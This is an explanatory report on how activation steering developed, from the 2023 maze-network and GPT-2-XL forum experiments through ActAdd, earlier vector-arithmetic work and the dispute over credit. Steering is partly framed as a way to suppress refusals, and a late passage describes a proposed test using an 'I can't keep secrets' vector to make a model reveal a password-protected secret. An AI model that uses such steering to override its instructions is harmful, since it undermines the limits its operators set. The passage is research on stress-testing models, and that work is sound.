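# How activation steering spread from forum experiments to a standard method

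## What activation steering does inside a model

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the network's internal state while it runs. It leaves the trained network and the user's text unchanged. People mostly use it on large language models, to push the output towards or away from some property, such as a topic, a mood, a tendency to flatter, or a habit of refusing requests. In 2023, a small team posted early experiments on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. Three years later, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), a machine-learning conference paper, introduced steering as a popular way to control a model after training.

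The operation is a single addition. Seeing what gets added to what takes a rough picture of how a language model computes.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a paragraph, it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The model computes the probabilities using weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input. Along the way, it produces activations, which are intermediate numbers that depend on the input. Steering changes these activations but not the weights.

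Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL, the 2019 OpenAI model that the LessWrong team used, has 48 layers and represents each token with 1,600 numbers. Steering researchers mostly picture this process in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into next-token probabilities.

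Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write each layer as two additions, where h_i is the stream at the i-th token:

h̃_i = h_i + Attention(h_1, …, h_i)

next h_i = h̃_i + MLP(h̃_i)

Attention moves information between tokens. Its output at one position depends on the streams at that position and all earlier ones. The MLP, a small ordinary neural network, works on one position at a time. A change at one token can therefore affect any later token, but not earlier ones.

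This design suits steering well. The layers pass information along by adding vectors, so a vector from outside enters the stream in the same form as a layer's own output. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it, so a vector added at an early layer can influence all the layers after it.

### The addition, worked through

In symbols, steering is

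h' = h + c·v

where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, v is the steering vector, c is a number called the coefficient, and h' is the stream with which the model carries on. A positive coefficient pushes the output towards the property and a negative one pushes it away.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) give a toy example in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, the paper that grew out of the forum experiments. The example treats the stream at each token as one number instead of 1,600. GPT-2-XL splits the prompt "I love dogs" into four tokens: a marker that opens every text, then "I", "love" and "dogs". Just before layer 6, the four streams hold −10, 20, 35 and 5.

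Now we run the model on the single word "wedding". This makes two tokens, the opening marker and the word, and just before layer 6 their streams hold −10 and 36. We save these two numbers as the steering vector. Then we start again on "I love dogs", pause before layer 6, add the saved numbers to the first two streams, and let the model finish. To steer twice as hard, we add −20 and 72 instead.

| Stream just before layer 6 | Opening marker | "I" | "love" | "dogs" |
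|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Steered, coefficient 1 | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |
| Steered, coefficient 2 | −30 | 92 | 35 | 5 |

Only the 36 relates to weddings. The first column is for the marker that opens both texts. Nothing comes before the marker, so its stream is −10 in both runs. In practice, people usually subtract the activations of a second, contrasting prompt, which cancels the marker's activations to zero.

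The last column matters more because the model predicts the next word from the final number at "dogs". Steering adds nothing directly to "dogs", and its stream before layer 6 is 5 with or without steering. But by the top of the stack in the toy example, the number is 15 instead of 12, because attention in the later layers has carried the change forward from the earlier tokens.

With real vectors, each cell in the table holds 1,600 numbers, so v is a direction in a 1,600-dimensional space. The usual explanation for why moving along a direction has a meaningful effect is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space, so moving further along a concept's direction gives more of that concept. Steering can work even if the hypothesis doesn't hold everywhere. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues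 (2026) rely on a weaker version, in which the structure is approximately linear in enough places to be useful. Even that wasn't guaranteed, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they were surprised a model could combine separate runs in this way, since nobody had trained it to.

### What the user has to choose

The formula leaves open where v comes from, at which layer and positions to add it, and how large c should be.

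The simplest way to compute v uses a contrast pair, two inputs that differ mainly in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". The user runs the model on each input and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Most later work averages these differences over many pairs, and some methods find the vector by optimisation instead.

Nobody has a formula for choosing the right layer in advance. Turner and colleagues found that middle layers worked best and that, in practice, they could carry settings over from one use to the next without a new search. But Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report in *Sweep Less, Steer More* that the best layer often differs between behaviours and between models. Their full search covered 22 layers at 5 strengths each, or 110 steered runs per behaviour, and has to be repeated for each new model.

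They also tested a shortcut for choosing the layer. At each layer, they measured how well v separates the positive and negative examples by dividing the gap between the two groups' averages along v by their typical spread. This takes almost no extra compute because the activations are already there from building the vector. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers with the best separation took 15 runs, far fewer than the full search, and recovered a median of 97% of the full search's improvement. They still had to find the strength by trial and error.

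The toy example steers the first two tokens of the prompt, while many later methods add the same vector at every token the model generates. Zhu and Zhu question whether steering every token is necessary. Across four models and five tasks, they steered only the last token of the prompt, or a span of five tokens starting there. This often kept much of the effect and did less harm to the models' scores on general tests. In one example, steering a single token led the model to open with "Sorry", and it then refused the request without further steering. Their experiments don't show whether the altered activations sustain such an effect or the model is just continuing from the words it has already produced.

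Steering strength needs the most careful choice. The typical length of the residual stream varies with depth and between model families. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that the same coefficient can therefore be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another, so it sets the strength as a fraction of the current activation's length.

A steering vector has no visible effect if it is too small and breaks the model if it is too large. Large vectors cause trouble because models of this kind rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer uses it, which shrinks the original signal. If the added vector is ten times as long as the stream, roughly ten elevenths of what the next layer receives is steering vector, and only about one eleventh comes from the user's sentence.

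In the small models tested in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), some of the resulting text collapsed into repetition ("contentment contentment"), and some became incoherent, in one model with stray Chinese tokens. Automatic checks can miss the repetition because a common measure of fluency, perplexity, is low when a language model finds a text predictable, and repeated words are easy to predict.

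Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured what happens between these extremes for 50 behaviours on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. As they raised the coefficient from 1 to 20, the target trait generally grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate value and then faded, while the answers steadily became less coherent and less relevant to the question. Steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, against about 80 for prompted answers. The steered average appears to cover the whole range of coefficients, including impractical ones, so it probably overstates the damage from a well-tuned vector. The steady loss of quality as steering grew stronger in this set-up is a more useful finding than the average.

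Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a similar rise and fall mathematically. In a simplified model where each concept is a separate set of words, they prove that as the coefficient c grows, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then drops. Words outside the target concept peak earlier. This leaves a range of coefficients, which they call a "sweet spot", where the model already favours words from the concept but its predictions have not yet collapsed onto a handful of them. Real concepts don't divide into separate word lists, but experiments on eleven language models supported the predictions. The location of the peak depends on the prompt, so a value of c that works for one prompt may not work for another.

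### Steering beside prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting and fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights) are the older ways to change a model's behaviour. Ostermann and colleagues distinguish the methods by what each one modifies, which mostly explains how they differ in cost and access.

| | What it changes | What it costs | What access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Almost nothing, apart from room in the model's context | A chat window |
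| Fine-tuning | The weights, lastingly | Training data and computing power for training | The weights, or a training service from the model's owner |
| Steering | The activations, for as long as someone keeps adding the vector | A few runs to make the vector, then the search for layer and strength | The activations of the running model |

Steering takes little compute because it needs no backward passes, the computations used in training to work out how to adjust each weight. Turner and colleagues stress that any machine that can run a model can therefore steer it. They found most of their example pairs in minutes. A user can also adjust the coefficient smoothly or turn steering off, whereas fine-tuning is hard to undo.

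Steering probably can't add something that the model lacks. Turner and colleagues doubted that it could teach a new skill, and Bas and Novak's results suggest the same. For personality traits, their steered model scored 90.8 out of 100 and the same model with a prompt scored 87.9. For impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. They argue that a vector can strengthen a disposition that is already active in the model, but doesn't easily bring in the specific knowledge that an impersonation needs. A prompt that names Marie Curie calls up that knowledge directly.

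Prompting also changes a model's activations, so it is less distinct from steering than the table suggests. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) describe prompting as a kind of steering whose strength varies from token to token. Zhu and Zhu prove a narrow version of this connection for a single attention unit. If the rest of the context is fixed and some mathematical conditions are met, adding a particular vector to an existing token exactly reproduces the effect of an extra prompt token. They don't claim that this extends to a whole model generating freely.

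Steering can change a model's activations in ways that no prompt can. For example, a user can add three times the activations of "wedding" at one position and subtract three times those of a blank space. This extra freedom does not necessarily give better results. Zhu and Zhu describe prompting as still a strong baseline that often balances control and text quality better.

Access to models shaped the technique's history. A company that offers its model only through a website or a programming interface typically lets customers send and receive text. Turner and colleagues listed this among the method's limits, since such interfaces generally don't expose intermediate activations. The company can steer its own model, but outsiders can steer only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Someone who had such a model and a computer able to run it needed very little else, and didn't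 have to collect a dataset or ask for permission.

Many people took up steering. Ostermann and colleagues counted abstracts from major language-technology and machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that a growing share were about steering. They also found that practitioners still wrote their own code and tuned by hand, without the shared tools that fine-tuning has had for years. This report examines how steering became a standard method without a central programme directing it, and what it gained and lost as a result.

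## The forum experiments of 2023

The work that brought activation steering to language models began with a maze-solving network. In early 2023 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner was mentoring Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors. They wanted to find out what goals a trained network pursues, and they chose this one because they could watch its behaviour on a map.

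### The cheese vector

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to guide a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. The network is small, with 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch. At every step it receives a picture of the whole maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes fetches it and sometimes walks past it towards the top right, where the cheese was during training.

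Turner's first idea for changing this was to subtract a vector from the network's activations. The team ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, with the mouse at its starting square in both. They took the activations from about halfway through the network and subtracted one set from the other, which gave a list of 32,768 numbers they called the cheese vector. Then, as the mouse moved through the maze, they subtracted this vector from the activations at every step.

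Subtracting the vector has to work at the starting square, because taking the difference away from the activations with cheese leaves the activations without cheese. It isn't guaranteed to work elsewhere in the maze, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is. The team tested it in 100 mazes, at the fork where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top right. Subtracting the vector cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent.

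Two other results were harder to explain as a change of goals. Adding the vector should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it did almost nothing. And a vector from one maze usually failed in another unless the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one spot in the picture. That would explain why the vector depends on the cheese's position, and also why adding it does little, since a network that already detects the cheese gains little from a stronger signal. The paper that came out of this work, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), likewise concluded that the subtraction often amounts to stopping the network from perceiving cheese at that location.

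Grietzer also looked through the activations that the vector affected and found a 16×16 grid of numbers that peaks wherever the cheese is. Setting a single number in this grid to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching place in the maze. Mini and colleagues eventually identified eleven such grids. Editing all eleven still moved the mouse less reliably than moving the actual cheese, so the network must track the cheese in other ways too.

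### The top-right vector

A teammate objected that if the method were general, the maze should yield more than one vector. Turner agreed, although he had looked for others in January and found none. This time he compared a maze with an altered copy in which the mouse could get further up into the top-right corner. He gave his first attempt a 30% chance of working, and it worked.

Adding this top-right vector drew the mouse into the corner in mazes where it normally stopped short. Unlike the cheese vector, it transferred to mazes with quite different walls, though vectors from small mazes sent the mouse along odd routes in large ones. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner. But subtracting the top-right vector barely reduced the mouse's visits to the corner, and Turner couldn't explain why either vector worked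 in only one direction.

He described the top-right vector, with some hedging, as making the network "want" the corner more. A reader suggested that it instead changes how the network represents the maze. The two mazes used to compute the vector differ in whether a path leads to the corner, so the obvious guess is that adding the vector makes the network respond as if such a path existed. Both explanations predict that the mouse will walk to the corner, and the experiments didn't distinguish between them.

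The effect appeared in more than one network. Langosco's group had trained fifteen, each with the cheese placed in a different region, and Turner had deliberately avoided looking at results from the other fourteen. He registered a prediction, with 80% confidence, that the cheese vector would visibly work on at least seven of them. It worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, though one case was somewhat ambiguous.

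### A conjecture, with odds attached

Turner, who writes on the forum as TurnTrout, explained in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* that each team member had recorded forecasts like these throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias. He invited readers to record their own before the results came out. One reader gave a 30% chance that the team could change where the mouse was trying to go without damaging its general ability to solve mazes.

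The most important forecast was about language models, and Turner had based it on the cheese vector. He called it the algebraic value-editing conjecture. It holds that very simple arithmetic on activations can deeply change many safety-relevant properties of a model without retraining. In his example, one runs the model on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice continuations, takes the difference in activations, and adds this "niceness vector" to later runs.

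The conjecture was based on shard theory, a hypothesis Turner favoured about how trained networks come to have goals. It holds that a network has many partial goals rather than a single overriding one, and that the situation determines which of them are active. Since the weights stay fixed, any record of which goals are active must be in the activations. If so, editing the activations could switch goals. The maze network did behave as though it had several goals. Mini and colleagues could use three distances in the maze to predict with 82% accuracy whether the mouse would go for the cheese, whereas always guessing that it would was right 71% of the time.

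Turner published his estimates of the probability that the method could quickly change a language model's tendencies, such as its tendency to be nice. He started at 60%, dropped to 35% on 4 March after several other vectors had failed in the maze, and rose to 65% five days later after seeing new results and some related work. He then asked readers to forecast the team's first language-model experiments. One reader put 85% on at least one vector working, 80% each on vectors for "love" and "accepting death", 50% on "truth-telling", and 85% on "speaking French".

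### Love minus Hate

The team published its language-model results on LessWrong on 13 May 2023. The experiments used GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. In the opening example, the prompt was "I hate you because", and the unmodified model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". When the team added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector at the start of the prompt, just before layer 6, with a coefficient of 5, the model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

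Another pair, "Anger" minus "Calm", produced abusive text at layer 20. A vector made from "Bush did 9/11 because", minus blank space, led the model to write that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison. Another, made from two sentences about who lives in Berkeley, produced text about a large dragon collection. The authors claimed to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors not found by optimisation, but commenters disputed this.

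Two experiments tested whether any large disturbance would have the same effect, and whether the vector merely acts like an extra word in the prompt. A random vector as long as "Anger" minus "Calm" left the text much as it was and no angrier, even though it shifted next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did across dozens of prompts. The second experiment used the raw vectors for the two words, before any layer had processed them. Adding their difference at layer 20 made the completions no angrier than usual. Using activations from just before layer 2 worked somewhat, and using those from layer 20 itself worked best. Much of the steering effect therefore comes from what the model's own layers compute about the words.

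### Measuring with perplexity

Striking completions are easy to pick out, so the authors also measured how steering changed the model's predictions of text that already existed. They did this with perplexity. For a text of N tokens, where the model gave the i-th token probability p_i before seeing it, the perplexity is

exp( −(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_N) / N )

If a model gives each token in a text a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20, as though it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. The authors divided the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's, so a ratio below 1 means steering made the text easier to predict.

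They asked GPT-4 to write about trends in the wedding and shipping industries, and split the results into sentences. Then they steered GPT-2-XL with a "weddings" vector, made by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for the word, and tried adding it before each of the 48 layers. A good vector should lower the ratio for wedding sentences and leave it at about 1 for shipping sentences. Before layer 9, the vector made the shipping sentences noticeably harder to predict. From layers 10 to 17, it lowered the ratio for wedding sentences without making shipping sentences harder to predict. In the last layers it had little effect. The ratio followed the same pattern across layers for an encyclopedia text about Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread.

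They also varied the coefficient from −1 to 4 at two layers. At layer 6, larger coefficients improved predictions of wedding text but sharply worsened predictions of other text. At layer 16, the vector became more effective up to a coefficient of about 3 without worsening predictions of other text, but larger coefficients did damage there too. Several of the examples they showcased had used coefficients above 3, and they conceded that some of these had probably degraded the model.

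The comparison with prompting used layer 16 and a coefficient of 1. In one condition the authors added the "weddings" vector. In the other they left the activations alone and put the word "weddings" in front of every sentence. Turner and colleagues give these perplexity ratios:

| | Adding the vector | Prepending the word |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Other sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

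The vector and the prepended word have similar effects on wedding text. A ratio of 0.875 means that the model gave each token roughly 14% more probability than before, and 0.890 means about 12% more. On the other text, the vector didn't reduce the probability the model gave to each token, but the prepended word reduced it by about 12%, presumably because a text that starts with "weddings" isn't usually about shipping.

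This is decent evidence that adding a vector does something different from inserting a word. It is weak evidence on whether steering beats prompting, since nobody trying to get a model to talk about weddings would put only that word in front of a sentence. The researchers acknowledged this and suggested that a sensible prompt would instruct the model to talk about weddings a lot. Layer 16 was also a favourable choice, because adding the vector at an early layer harmed results on the shipping sentences as well.

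A second vector, made from the word "worst", was less selective. In a test on reviews of a Las Vegas buffet restaurant, it lowered perplexity on negative reviews, meaning the model predicted them more easily, as intended. But from layer 4 onwards it also lowered perplexity on neutral and positive reviews, by smaller amounts.

### Failures and selection

The reader's most confident forecast for a particular vector, that one would make GPT-2-XL speak French, was wrong. The team had not found one after about an hour of trying. Their attempt used "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is", and the steered model wrote in English that "the 'appelle' is a mare". The love vector worked, and a "Want to die" vector moved one passage towards accepting death, but the team showed no vector for truth-telling.

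Conditional instructions failed too. A vector built from a sentence about screaming after the word "goose" produced garbled text that didn't follow the rule. This is a serious limit, because much of what people want from a model has the form "when this happens, do that".

How well a vector worked depended on its wording and coefficient in ways that nobody could predict and the authors could not explain. "Love" produced loving text only when something else was subtracted from it. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case did very little, even though that vector was about as long. Another vector, built from a pair of sentences, made the model write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, but small changes to the sentences made it much less effective. A wedding vector made the text unreadable at a coefficient of 100, while the anger vector gave readable text at 2,000.

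Turner and colleagues disclosed how they chose their examples. For most, they generated three completions and printed the best. For the opening example, they picked from thirty because they wanted a dramatic change without swearing. They had twelve vectors that they thought showed off the method, and left out one whose first three completions were unimpressive. They also worried about the settings that control randomness in the model's word choice, so they asked an outside researcher, who didn't know their values, to find good settings for the unsteered model. All of their examples still worked with those settings.

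Choosing the best of three is mild selection for an AI demonstration. The team had already selected more heavily by trying pairs of words until some worked, and there is no full count of the pairs that failed. The examples therefore show that some vectors have large and specific effects, but not how often a new vector would. Other researchers later tested that systematically.

### From a forum post to a paper

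Turner, Monte MacDiarmid, David Udell, Lisa Thiergart and Mini wrote the post. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for the work with a grant. Nineteen people commented on drafts. The code went online with notebooks that reproduced the examples and let readers try their own word pairs. One version, for the smallest GPT-2, ran on a free account. The later paper lists modest hardware, a single workstation graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

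Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) published the paper, *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, in August 2023. In it they renamed the method Activation Addition, or ActAdd, because they now thought the old name, "algebraic value editing", assumed too much. Gavin Leech joined to turn the post into a paper and logged 190 hours on it.

The preprint added tests on text that the team had not written or commissioned. On a large collection of web pages, the wedding vector improved GPT-2-XL's predictions more on pages with more wedding words. When the model generated text, more than 90% of its completions mentioned weddings with the vector added at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector barely changed the model's answers to almost 30,000 fill-in-the-blank questions of general knowledge, such as what a salad spinner removes. The forum announcement, *ActAdd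 steering language models without optimization*, also described a speed test, in which steering increased running time by a smaller percentage in larger models.

The 90% figure and the lack of side effects come from different settings of the same vector. Layer 6 worked best for producing wedding talk, but the forum sweep had found damage to unrelated text there. The perplexity results on web pages come from layer 16.

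By October 2024, Turner and colleagues had added tests on newer models and standard benchmarks. On GPT-J, which is about four times the size of GPT-2-XL, the wedding vector had much the same effect as before. On Llama-13B, several of the original examples still worked, but the anger vector, the Eiffel Tower vector and a vector meant to prevent talk of people getting hurt did not. The main new tests used a "Love" minus "Hate" vector to make text less toxic and to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Turner and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results for reducing toxicity and turning negative reviews positive.

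ActAdd's sentiment record came from an uneven comparison between methods tested on different models. ActAdd succeeded in 67% of cases on Llama 3, while the best rival, PREADD, reached 62% on OPT, an older model. On OPT, ActAdd succeeded in 56% of cases. Its text was, however, far more fluent than PREADD's.

A later version, for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICLR, dropped the claim. Turner and colleagues now tested the other methods on the same Llama model as ActAdd and added newer methods to the comparison. ActAdd cut toxicity by 20% on one benchmark, compared with 29% for the best method. On posts from the message board /pol/, it cut toxicity by 6%, compared with 37% for the best method. ActAdd was better than a simple prompt at reversing the sentiment of reviews, but worse than other methods.

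This time, steering clearly made the model's writing less fluent. On the /pol/ test, the perplexity of the text it wrote rose from 19 to 48, while the best rival method left perplexity almost unchanged. The 0.994 in the forum post was a different measurement, made with another model and a gentler vector on text that somebody else had written. A steered model can still predict other people's text as well as before, even when its own writing gets worse. The abstract now described ActAdd as preserving performance on unrelated tasks only "sometimes".

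### Choosing a model's goals

Beyond controlling topics, Turner hoped in the May post that people would be able to choose which of a model's goals to activate, and how strongly, while the model was running. If separate vectors could be combined without interfering with one another, a few of them would give one model many possible characters. He and his coauthors also acknowledged that the technique might only ever make cute changes of style.

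Turner listed three conditions for a "be helpful" vector to work. First, the model's weights must already contain the machinery for being helpful, so he did not expect steering to replace training. Second, some direction in activation space must engage that machinery without disturbing much else, which he expected to be true if shard theory was right. Third, there must be a pair of inputs whose activations differ mainly along that direction. He thought such a pair would probably exist if the direction did, but that finding it would be the hard part.

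The experiments support the narrower claim that a direction computed from as few as two inputs can cause a specific change in what a network does, across many inputs that weren't used to compute it. This was a real discovery about how these networks work, whether or not ActAdd beat other methods. It is less clear whether the directions act on goals. The maze experiments came closest to showing this because the mouse moves toward a place, but a change in perception explains the results about as well as a change in motivation. GPT-2-XL continues text, and writing lovingly after "I hate you because" does not clearly show that it has acquired a loving aim. In 2024, Turner judged that the conjecture seemed true and called it his most successful prediction. That is fair for the arithmetic, which did transfer to language models, but these experiments did not measure enough to support the word "deeply"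 in the conjecture.

The engineer Tristan Hume had suggested testing whether steering could make a model reveal a secret. Researchers would tell a capable model to keep a secret unless someone gave the password, and check that it did. They would then add an "I can't keep secrets" vector and see whether the model revealed the secret in a range of situations. Turner estimated a 65% chance of a competent team managing this within eight months. The experiments that Turner and colleagues ran for their paper, all listed in its October 2024 version, measured topics, sentiment, toxicity and side effects, but did not include Hume's test.

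## Earlier and parallel work, and the dispute over credit

Researchers had been doing arithmetic on networks' internal representations for ten years before the forum team's post, first with words, then with pictures of faces, and eventually inside language models. The team acknowledged in the post that it had not invented steering with an added vector, and claimed only to be the first to do it in a language model without optimisation. In the comments, readers argued about how much of an advance that was, and about whether people on LessWrong knew the academic literature well enough to judge.

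### Words and faces

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues trained simple networks to predict words from their context. As a by-product, each word received a vector, and these vectors turned out to obey a rough arithmetic:

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Mikolov's group added and subtracted word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "woman" gives a direction for gender that can be added to other words' vectors. Subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" gives a direction that leads from "France" to a point near "Paris". Turner's team later did the same kind of subtraction with "Love" and "Hate". But Mikolov's group used one fixed vector per word, and their sums didn't change the behaviour of a running network.

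In image generation, they did. Some generators turn a vector into a picture, so editing the vector edits the picture. Building on work by Larsen and colleagues, White (2016) described a "smile vector" in *Sampling Generative Networks*:

smile vector = average over smiling faces − average over unsmiling faces

White's smile vector was the difference between the average vectors for smiling and non-smiling faces. Adding it to the vector for a neutral face produced a smile, and a larger coefficient produced a broader one. Taking a difference of means later became a common way to build steering vectors for language models. Women in the photo collection smiled more often than men, so the smile vector also made faces less masculine. White fixed this by balancing the sexes in the averages. Steering vectors for language models have the same problem, because they include every average difference between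 the two sets of examples, including unintended ones.

In the same year, Upchurch and colleagues made faces look older, or gave them glasses, by moving the internal features of pretrained image networks along a straight line, although the networks had not been trained for such edits. Gabriel Goh extracted meaningful directions from image and language models in 2017 and asked why this structure should exist. Turner's team asked much the same about GPT-2-XL six years later.

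### Searching for vectors in language models

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) is an early example of changing a language model's activations to control its text. The user supplies a second model that scores text for some property, such as a positive tone. Before each token, the system works backwards from that score to find a change in the stored activations that would raise it, then generates the token from the changed activations. The method can produce a cheerful continuation of a prompt about a dead dog, but it requires a scoring model for every property and a new search for every token.

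Subramani and colleagues (2022) came much closer to the forum method, and they already used the name "steering vectors". They worked with the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, about a thirteenth as many as GPT-2-XL. They chose a target sentence, such as "I love dogs", and started from a random vector z. Keeping the model's weights fixed, they adjusted z by gradient descent (many small steps, each in the direction that helps most) to raise

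log p(w_1 | z) + log p(w_2 | w_1, z) + … + log p(w_N | w_1, …, w_(N−1), z)

Here w_1 to w_N are the tokens of the sentence, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token when z is added to its residual stream. By the end, the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. Different random starts led to different vectors for the same sentence, but their average also produced it. The group could also change a text's sentiment by adding and subtracting vectors.

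The name, the addition to the residual stream and the arithmetic on vectors had all appeared in the academic literature a year before the forum post. The main drawback of the earlier method was that every new vector needed its own round of gradient descent.

### Parallel work, December 2022 to May 2023

Ilharco, Schmidt and colleagues released *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* in December 2022. They did the arithmetic on weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights θ from the new weights θ′:

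τ = θ′ − θ

Adding the "task vector" τ to the original model gives it more of what the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting τ gives it less. For example, one can make a model less toxic by fine-tuning a copy on toxic text and subtracting the resulting vector from the original. LessWrong also carried a post on causal directions in language models that month, so the general subject wasn't new to the forum either.

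Hernandez and colleagues (2023) edited facts in GPT-J by adding an optimised vector at a single token position. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, worked with Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. He trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the state of each square from the network's activations. When he added or subtracted vectors along the probes' directions, the network predicted moves as though the pieces on the board had changed. Editing two squares at once had a weaker and more fragile effect.

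Merullo and colleagues (2023) studied how a model names a country's capital. They found that "Poland" appears in the residual stream first, and that the MLP in layer 19 then adds a vector that turns it into "Warsaw". When they added this vector in an unrelated context, it turned "China" into "Beijing".

### What the forum post added

| Work | Where the vector came from | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
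| Mikolov and colleagues | The difference between two words' vectors | Another word's vector |
| White | The difference between averages over labelled faces | The input to an image generator |
| Dathathri and colleagues | A search guided by a scoring model, repeated as the text grows | A language model's stored activations |
| Subramani and colleagues | Gradient descent towards one sentence | The residual stream |
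| Ilharco and colleagues | Fine-tuning, then subtracting the old weights | The weights |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Optimisation | The residual stream at one position |
| Nanda | Probes trained on board positions | The residual stream |
| Merullo and colleagues | A layer's output, copied from another run | The residual stream |
| The forum team | The difference between two prompts' activations | The residual stream, usually at the first few positions |

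To make a vector, the forum team needed two short phrases and one run of the model on each. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the June 2024 version of the paper that grew out of the post, describes the vectors as "computed (with forward passes) rather than learned (with backward passes)". A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model.

Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's saved time and also made success more informative. Gradient descent can search the whole activation space for any vector that works, so finding one reveals fairly little about how the model organises concepts. Subtraction involves no such search, so if the resulting vector works, the model must already have had something like a direction for the property being steered. The team made this argument in the post, and it is reasonable, although trying word pairs by hand is also a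 search, if a far weaker one.

The claim to be first is harder to defend. Merullo's group had also copied a vector out of an ordinary run and added it elsewhere, and the team itself listed this as parallel work. One commenter pointed to Geva and colleagues (2022), who had found meaningful directions by having graduate students read the words most associated with each one. Neither group offered a general method for turning any two phrases into a vector to try.

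### The argument in the comments

The dispute started when Thomas Kwa, who had given feedback on the work, called it the most impressive concrete achievement he had seen in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He said it lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point. When asked what he was comparing it with, he discussed training from human feedback, AI debate, interpretability and adversarial training, but not image editing or earlier work on controlling generated text.

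A machine-learning researcher who posts as Dan H then asked for a more thorough comparison with related work. He wrote that papers usually cite ten or more related works, and that he had spent several minutes looking for task arithmetic before finding one sentence about it in a footnote. A moderator, Habryka, replied that the related-work section already cited about ten works. A formatting break had made the section appear to end after two paragraphs. Turner later counted 14 papers, some of them in footnotes.

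Dan H accepted the correction but still objected. He asked what the excitement suggested about the community's ability to notice progress that isn't posted on its own forum, if academics with no particular interest in AI catastrophe had published a similar idea five months earlier.

Another commenter answered that a task vector takes many backward passes over a lot of data, while an activation vector takes almost none of either. Dan H asked whether activation vectors also performed worse. The commenter agreed that a reviewer could reasonably request a direct comparison, for instance on reducing toxicity.

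Turner called task arithmetic exciting and complementary to his own work. He thought activation vectors might affect properties of a model that fine-tuning can't. But he wrote that task vectors would probably matter more if activation vectors made only superficial changes of style, and he didn't yet know whether that was true.

The most detailed criticism came from another researcher, jsteinhardt, whose forum comments are collected in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*. Turner said he had written the related-work section with jsteinhardt's earlier complaint in mind that most LessWrong posts neither cite previous work nor explain how they relate to it. Even so, jsteinhardt couldn't tell whether the method was basically the same as task arithmetic and assumed that it was. Turner replied that the two were very different because his team changed activations and not weights, and he offered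 a clearer paragraph saying so.

In a longer comment, jsteinhardt praised the post as far more thorough than nearly everything else on the site, but argued that it adapted well-explored ideas to a new use. On this view, methods are variations on one idea whether they find a direction by training or averaging, apply it to weights or activations, or work with images or text. The closest precedent was the work on image models. Calling the method "a new way of interacting" with language models could therefore mislead readers, and jsteinhardt gave Kwa's reaction as an example.

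Part of this argument was that simple averaging is more or less one step of gradient descent. The comment didn't include a derivation, but a standard case bears it out. Suppose we train a probe w so that the score w·h is high for activations h from positive examples and low for negative ones. Logistic regression does this by reducing the average of

log(1 + exp(−y w·h))

where y is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. If we start from w = 0, with equally many examples of each kind, the first step of gradient descent with step size η gives

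w = (η/4) × (average of positive h − average of negative h)

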